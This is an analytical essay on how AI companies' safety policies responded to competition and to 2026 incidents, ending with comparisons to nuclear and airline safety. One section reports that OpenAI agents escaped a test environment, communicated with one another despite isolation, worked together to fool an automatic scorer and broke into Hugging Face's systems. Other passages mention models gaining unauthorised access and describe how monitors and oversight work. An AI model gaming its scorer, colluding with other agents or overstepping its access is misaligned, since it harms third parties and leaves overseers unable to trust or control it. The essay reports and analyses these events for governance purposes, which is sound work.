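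In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI call this the policy's most significant update so far. Others are harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

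Anthropic's answer is partly that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as it clarified in April 2026. Its policy now also commits it to "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the table does not cover. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers already create, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, and Anthropic must explain how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors. These duties make a decision to continue more visible and somewhat harder to take, but the freedom to pause gives outsiders much less assurance than an obligation would.

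#### Changes close to a threshold

Anthropic cites competition as its reason, but the timing also fits a company nearing its own limits. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its rules, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. In the same month, it therefore did more than its old rules required for one model and dropped the promise that would have been most burdensome later.

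Anthropic made a smaller change even closer to crossing a threshold. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its next level, ASL-3, by excluding more kinds of insiders from the thieves it had to guard against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic did not mention competitors in explaining the change. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the company reached this conclusion just as the standard was about to apply.

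Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research, the one most relevant to losing control of AI. Under the July 2026 wording, its models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if progress doubles in speed, AI is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

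Readers could have taken the February wording to mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling of the overall rate of progress. The difference matters because, by Kwa's estimate, coding agents alone would have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. In July the company added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and AI tools doubled it again, Anthropic would be relying heavily on AI for its research but would not have crossed the threshold.

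Anthropic says the April change clarifies what it had always meant. It defends the July change by arguing that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress is less likely to accelerate. Both arguments are reasonable, since the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The revised threshold is still close. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling, though METR and Anthropic may use different baselines.

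Anthropic has also shifted the burden of proof. In October 2024 it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below its thresholds. It now considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that a model has crossed it. As a result, an inconclusive finding that would once have counted against a model can now leave it classified as below the threshold.

Of the policy's eight revisions since 2023, Anthropic attributes only the February 2026 rewrite to competition. That rewrite removed the policy's most expensive promise. Anthropic gave technical reasons for loosening other rules. In 2024, for example, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly. Some revisions made the rules stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the Trust demand an outside review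 of a risk report.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made its change earlier, in April 2025. Its revised framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

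The last condition lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot if the rival's are poor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival's block 50 percent. OpenAI could go down to 60 percent and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk might not prevent this, because attackers could already use the rival's model, and the worse that model's safeguards are, the less risk OpenAI would seem to add by weakening its own.

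That reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because any model could escape by itself, whereas an attacker needs only one badly protected model. If two developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 percent. If one relaxes its safeguards and its own chance rises to 10 percent, the combined chance becomes 14.5 percent. A company that applied OpenAI's conditions honestly would struggle to justify relaxing safeguards against its own model because a rival had been reckless. The clause covers all three kinds of ability without making this distinction.

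Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce this publicly, so outsiders could not easily tell how much that risk influenced a decision.

OpenAI says the conditions are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the clause under the heading of responding to shifts in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the parts of the framework that drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The blogger ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised than the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned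 models inside the company. But the blogger thought it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that could require safeguards under the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, and he did not think a company should stop tracking that ability. Neither side's argument depends on competition.

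### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 also warned that Google's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which at least lists what OpenAI must do before it lowers its standards.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a rival's release could affect whether a model met the threshold. The test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring about a catastrophe, and it would no longer do so uniquely if a competitor had already released an equally capable model.

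A threshold measured against the best tools already available can fail even if nobody rewrites it, because each better model raises the baseline. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it makes an attacker 50 percent more effective than the best existing tool does, and each new model is 10 percent better than the last. No model ever crosses the threshold, but after five releases attackers are 61 percent more effective than at the start. OpenAI avoids this problem for known biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

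xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on test scores. It aimed for a model to give dishonest answers less than half of the time on a benchmark called MASK. Outsiders can check a numerical target like this much more easily than a company's overall judgment, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have met it.

### When a threshold led to stronger safeguards

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The protections include separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and tighter security against theft. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to keep protections at least this strong, whatever its competitors do.

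OpenAI began preparing safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology. Under its framework, this work starts once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has. One would expect this of a company that wants to avoid a long delay later.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice with Astra in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

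A security incident that summer had also pushed OpenAI towards stronger safeguards, but the company says it extended its monitoring requirement solely because it had decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. The monitoring, which had an overhead of about 20 percent, had applied to training and evaluations and was extended to all use of the model with tools. The pauses also delayed safety research, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

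On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests with prompts designed to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Most paying customers had to wait a few more days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

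OpenAI's response was milder than the wording of its framework might suggest. The framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some work on Astra continued under the new controls. This complied with the framework only if the controls OpenAI announced on August 7 count as the safeguards it had to specify. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new practices as still in preparation.

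#### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. It released Astra 27 days after its first announcement about the model. If a company had sales of $1 billion a week and a new model would raise them by 10 percent, a 27-day delay would cost it about $390 million in lost sales. This is an upper limit under those assumptions, since ordinary testing and preparation would have taken some of the time anyway. OpenAI also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28, which may have delayed later models.

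Safeguards that stay in place after release could cost more than the delay. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If these interruptions cost the same company 1 percent of its sales, or $10 million a week, the total would pass $390 million after 39 weeks. The company would then have a financial reason to reduce false alarms, by building more accurate monitors or by letting more suspicious activity through.

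Anthropic loses fewer sales by offering the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic loses business only from customers who need the blocked abilities and do not qualify for Mythos, and it can sell everyone else a model it might otherwise have had to withhold. Its July 2026 policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so it seems to have adopted Fable's cyber safeguards without such a threshold requiring them.

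### Do the rules respond to rivals or to danger?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks require more safeguards as models get closer to dangerous capabilities. Neither framework allows the company to relax those safeguards because a model has become more profitable. The main reason either framework gives for doing less is rivals' behaviour.

Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closer to the three-link argument. Its 2025 policy promised to keep risks below an acceptable level, whereas the 2026 policy requires the company to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If benefits rise as models become more capable, the new test can justify accepting more risk. Anthropic weighs the benefits itself, though it counts benefits to the world rather than to its shareholders.

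The dates help a little to separate the effect of competition from the effect of being near a threshold. OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals in April 2025, when it believed none of its models could yet cause severe harm in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It expected such models soon but had not yet had to delay one. In August 2026, with a model at the Critical level and strong competition from Anthropic, it added safeguards and did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. Both episodes are evidence against the idea that being near a threshold is enough to make a company cut safety.

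Anthropic's rewrite is harder to interpret, because its models were approaching a threshold while competition was also increasing. A company might abandon a burdensome promise as the date for keeping it approached, even without rivals. Anthropic has written that if it were alone in the lead with a highly capable model, it would delay for as long as the lead lasted, but nobody has been able to test this. For less capable models, its main protections do not depend on rivals, so the exception for a close race matters most once a model can automate AI research, which is also when a delay would be most useful for keeping control.

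## Did the incidents of 2026 raise or lower the effort put into safety?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Competition between developers stayed intense for the rest of the year, which made it a fair test of how they respond to a visible warning. OpenAI slowed some of its work. Anthropic, its closest rival, at first saw no need to slow down, but later asked for rules that would slow all developers.

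### Did OpenAI cut safety before the incident?

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and these models had weaker safeguards than its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet, compromised some of the company's research systems, and obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

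Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. The behavior usually began with agents that had mistakenly been given an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. The attack grew out of a joint effort to fool the automatic scorer.

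The investigation can't show whether OpenAI had cut safety spending. Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.

By its own account, OpenAI had safeguards that it did not use in these tests. It already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in them. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, since the company improved its monitors after learning what to look for. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its ordinary products could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such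 tests.

Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models, so leaving these tests out saved some computing power. But OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. If so, it misjudged where the danger was, and it may not have left the tests out to save money. Only internal records could show whether a shortage of time or chips influenced that judgment.

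Another of the failures might have happened even with a larger budget. An internal team saw some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how significant it was, and the tests resumed.

The public evidence therefore shows no sign of a cut. It is consistent with a company whose safety effort was growing, but more slowly than its models' ability to do harm. In July, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones thoroughly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigation that also covered managers' decisions could show whether competition had played a part.

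### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, held back its largest planned run, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

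These steps overlapped with OpenAI's response to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. But in late July, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. That was more than a week before the company announced its concerns about Astra, so at least the first pause was a response to the incident.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause. Outside experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the incident cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost time may well have cost more, though a two-week pause in training would not necessarily delay a release by two weeks.

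OpenAI was also losing experienced safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the recent departures of its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams, but does not give a reason for each departure. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to slow down, because the people most likely to be alarmed by a model are also the ones they need to build its successor.

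Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet. Yet on August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Anthropic may have been right, since its incidents were less severe. Still, both companies had received a warning, and OpenAI, which had suffered the worst embarrassment, gave up more by pausing.

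### A petition for the option to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for doing this, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

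In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz estimates that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed the petition on the first day, based on staff totals from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

The Hugging Face incident probably gave the petition more attention, but it can't have been the only cause. The petition's stated concern is that AI could soon automate AI research and make progress too fast to control. On June 4, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

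Nate Soares complained that the petition was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz thought the mild wording was right, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether to act immediately. The breadth of support is therefore good evidence that many insiders wanted the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the drawbacks of doing so. Mowshowitz wanted companies to move resources into safety without waiting for any agreement, and thought all of them were "massively underinvesting" in it.

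### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published the essay in which he promised to redouble Anthropic's safety work. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

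His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify them.

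Anthropic committed only to the first step, embedded evaluators. This step costs money and somewhat reduces secrecy, but does not require a company to slow down. It helps with pacing mainly by letting each company check what its rivals are doing. In the economic models of racing, firms find restraint easier to sustain when they can see each other's otherwise hidden progress.

Amodei also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers. He now wanted more time because today's models cheat, deceive and break into systems, and researchers can study how this happens. If he is right, safety research becomes more productive as models become more dangerous, which is a reason to spend more on it near a critical threshold.

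Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*), but his reply included no commitment. President Trump rejected pacing and argued that it would help China.

凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI might not go public in 2026, given the state of AI safety. Anthropic filed to go public six weeks after Amodei's essay.

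### The White House accord

Trump's objection to slowing down did not prevent an agreement on safety. On September 29, he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
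- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. At its launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The text leaves open the possibility that the four layers could later become law.

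On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines for four goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. As of early December, the companies had promised these steps but not yet carried them out.

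Even if every company kept to the accord, it would not slow the race in Gan's model of three competing developers. Developers would still be rewarded for arriving early, and each would still consider only part of the danger it creates, so they would still put half of their computing power into capability research. Requiring the four layers by law would not change this, because each developer would still choose its own speed.

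Audits could reduce the danger in Gan's model by leading companies to do more or better safety research, but developers would respond by racing faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. Gan does not model the audits themselves, or what happens if one finds a serious fault. An auditor with the power to hold back an AI model could slow a developer down, but the accord does not penalize a company for ignoring its auditor. It also does not require companies to publish the results, so customers and rivals may never learn of a bad result.

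### Amodei's second essay

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law that would limit the speed of AI development as well as require audits. Companies would have to assess new models for risks, submit the models to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even before its release. The essay also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

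The waiting period is meant to address recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models immediately helps build the next, progress can become too fast for people to check. A delay between generations gives them time to find a model's flaws before it influences its successor.

Anthropic also took some steps that no law required. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, it delayed a pretraining run by six weeks, and it said it would experiment with a 14-day waiting period. The table separates what the two leading companies did in response to the year's events from what they promised and what they wanted from governments.

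| | Done or begun | Promised | Wanted from governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training, wider monitoring, a brief outside investigation | Employee-like access for evaluators, an outside auditor by December 31 | Tools for pacing |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a six-week delay to a pretraining run | A 14-day waiting period, an outside auditor by December 31 | Compulsory testing and evaluators, a 60- to 90-day waiting period, power to block models, talks with China |

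The actions in the first column increased safety effort, counting time as well as money, but by much less than the companies said the situation might require. Both companies kept releasing stronger models through the autumn, and the published measures of capability show no slowdown.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time such steps would gain. The figures are medians from very wide ranges.

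| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how much later those capabilities would arrive.

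### Is slowing down in one country enough?

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that Amodei's plan falls far short. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

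Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would have to wait for its benefits. The two sides disagree more about how much time safety research needs than about China. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead might be long enough to be useful if Amodei is right, but using all of it would still leave the hardest problems unsolved if Lifland is right.

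Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would hold back models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to decide how safe a model is.

### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies design the limits at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

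Karpf argues that embedded evaluators lack the legal backing of the supervisors inside banks that Amodei compares them to. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can lose access by being too critical. Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company, since AI companies can pay far more than a nonprofit. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron.

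METR's work on the Hugging Face incident shows that evaluators can uncover a lot while remaining in a weak position to criticise the companies they investigate. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Amodei's proposal to make access compulsory would remove part of this weakness, since companies could no longer withdraw access, but it would not change who pays the evaluators.

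The charge that limits protect established companies is partly right. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A common limit on speed would tend to preserve each company's position relative to its competitors, and compulsory audits would burden a small company more than Anthropic. The waiting period is different, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. If only the most advanced developer had to wait, its competitors could catch up.

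Protecting incumbents might also make the race less dangerous. In Gan's model, two competing developers put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three developers, the figures are 50 and 75 percent, and with four they are 95 and 81 percent. A rule that kept new developers out could therefore both enrich the incumbents and reduce the danger, which is a reason to have someone other than the incumbents write it.

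### Can a near miss reverse the pressure?

A near miss can make a developer more cautious by raising its estimate of the danger. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of disaster per step is equally likely to be 2 or 20 percent, an average of 11 percent. It then has an incident that would be five times as likely if the higher figure were true. The average rises to 17 percent, and a step that looked worthwhile may no longer be. But a rival that blames the incident on the other company's carelessness has no reason to change its estimate.

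This may help explain why OpenAI paused in the summer and Anthropic did not. Amodei argued in September that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic's own waiting period came more than two months later. OpenAI's case shows that a near miss can outweigh competition for some weeks, even when a delay is expensive. How much longer the effect lasts is uncertain. Freedman told Axios that it would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

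Acting alone works better for some kinds of safety than for others. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators on the same day Amodei announced them. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top" and says recruitment helps drive it. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also has to build very powerful models to keep its influence, and so encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

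One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than all of them slowing down. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only to 46 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three made the same cut. If the prize for winning is small compared with what each developer would keep anyway, a modest cut by one leads the others to speed up.

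A company that slows down alone therefore bears the full disadvantage of doing so and gets less than a third of the safety that a common rule would bring. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is the closest thing to a real trial of slowing down alone, but it is short and the company can end it at any time. It will become a serious test if a rival catches up while Anthropic is still waiting.

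## What happened to safety in other hazardous industries under competitive pressure?

Even if a rival catches up during Anthropic's waiting period, researchers will have no identical company that didn't wait to compare it with. Economists have had better data on nuclear power and aviation, where some companies faced more commercial pressure than others and public agencies recorded mishaps for decades. Because their studies count accidents and malfunctions, they can show whether pressure made an industry more dangerous, but not directly whether companies spent less on safety.

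### Nuclear plants that had to compete

American utilities used to sell nuclear power at prices that regulators set to cover costs. As electricity markets opened to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

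Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. For example, if mishaps fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, Hausman would attribute two of the four fewer mishaps to the sales, assuming that the sold reactors would have had two fewer anyway, as the others did.

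Hausman found that safety improved at nuclear reactors after they were sold. Half of the sales had taken place by about 2001. Hausman writes in a summary for the London School of Economics that the sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction and fewer serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. Other research found that the sales also raised generation by 10 percentage points, which could have led to more mishaps. But unsafe events are rare, so the safety estimates are noisy.

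Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai challenged the result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a published *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether competition made reactors safer, but neither reports that it made them more dangerous.

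Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor loses money. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so each day of operation brought their new owners large profits. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 for each megawatt-hour after running costs. A 30-day shutdown would then cost $14.4 million. A $1 million repair that lowers the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points would save $1.44 million on average, so even an owner that cares only about profit should pay for the repair. Utilities with guaranteed prices had less reason to make such repairs.

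### Airline profits and accidents

Low profits seem to have made some airlines less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because accidents can also reduce profits. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and industry-wide changes from year to year.

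Rose estimated that airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. Although the data contained nearly 1,000 accidents, the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines had managers who were good at both profit and safety.

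The link was strongest among small airlines, where Rose's figures imply roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents for the same rise in margin. She found no clear effect among the six largest, though the accident data were too imprecise to prove that the effect differed by airline size. The difference was clearer in data on lesser incidents from 1981 to 1986, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines but slightly more at large ones. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervises them more tightly.

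A later study by Madsen complicates this picture. According to Brigham Young University, it covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10 percent that profits differed from the target, in either direction, an accident was 7 percent less likely. One possible reason is that a small saving on safety matters most to managers who are about to narrowly meet or miss a target. In the experimental race described earlier, by contrast, participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

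### Why the two industries need not agree

Competition and low profits are different pressures. The reactors that Hausman studied faced more competition but were very profitable, so by Rose's reasoning they should have been safe. Rose also found no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the government stopped controlling airline fares and routes. The Cato Institute's *Airline Safety Debate* gives an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year before deregulation and 3.8 after. That fall is weak evidence by itself, because better technology was making flying safer anyway.

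Industries also differ in how quickly neglected maintenance hurts the owner. Poor maintenance can shut down a reactor within months, and the owner sees the loss immediately. An airline with 50,000 departures a year would expect an accident every 6.3 years at the lower of Rose's two accident rates and every 5.8 years at the higher. Its managers could cut maintenance, save money every year and never notice the difference in their own accident record. Passengers might not punish them either. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, writes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and attributes this to market failures.

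AI developers face both kinds of incentive. A failure that customers notice is like a reactor shutdown, while neglecting research on loss of control is more like an airline skipping maintenance. A developer short of money or close to a deadline has the most to gain from postponing that research.

### How organisations drift toward a limit

Companies can become less safe without anyone deciding to accept more danger. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. In this model, managers cut costs to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures move work toward the boundary of unsafe performance.

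People constantly try small variations in how they work and tend to keep those that save money or effort. If a shortcut causes no trouble, it becomes normal practice, and the next shortcut starts from there. When crossing the limit of safe operation is irreversible, people may discover where it was only by having an accident.

Backup protections can hide the drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails 1 percent of the time when needed. All three fail together one time in a million. If two of them decay until they fail half the time, the chance rises 2,500-fold, to 1 in 400. Yet the third safeguard still stops 99 percent of problems, so staff may see little sign that anything has changed.

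One person may not be able to see how close the boundary of safe operation is, because that depends on what others have done. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, different people had separately added equipment, allowed overloaded trucks and excess passengers, changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure. Rasmussen argues that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl also followed a gradual drift toward danger under pressure to cut costs. If one mistake had not set off such an accident, another probably would have.

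Ordinary pressure on costs and workload is enough to cause drift, even if each new shortcut saves no more than the last, whereas the three-link argument requires the rewards to grow near the limit.

Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins solve the problem, because people tend to use them up. AI developers may do the same with better safeguards. Safety campaigns work only while they continue to counteract the other pressures. He prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

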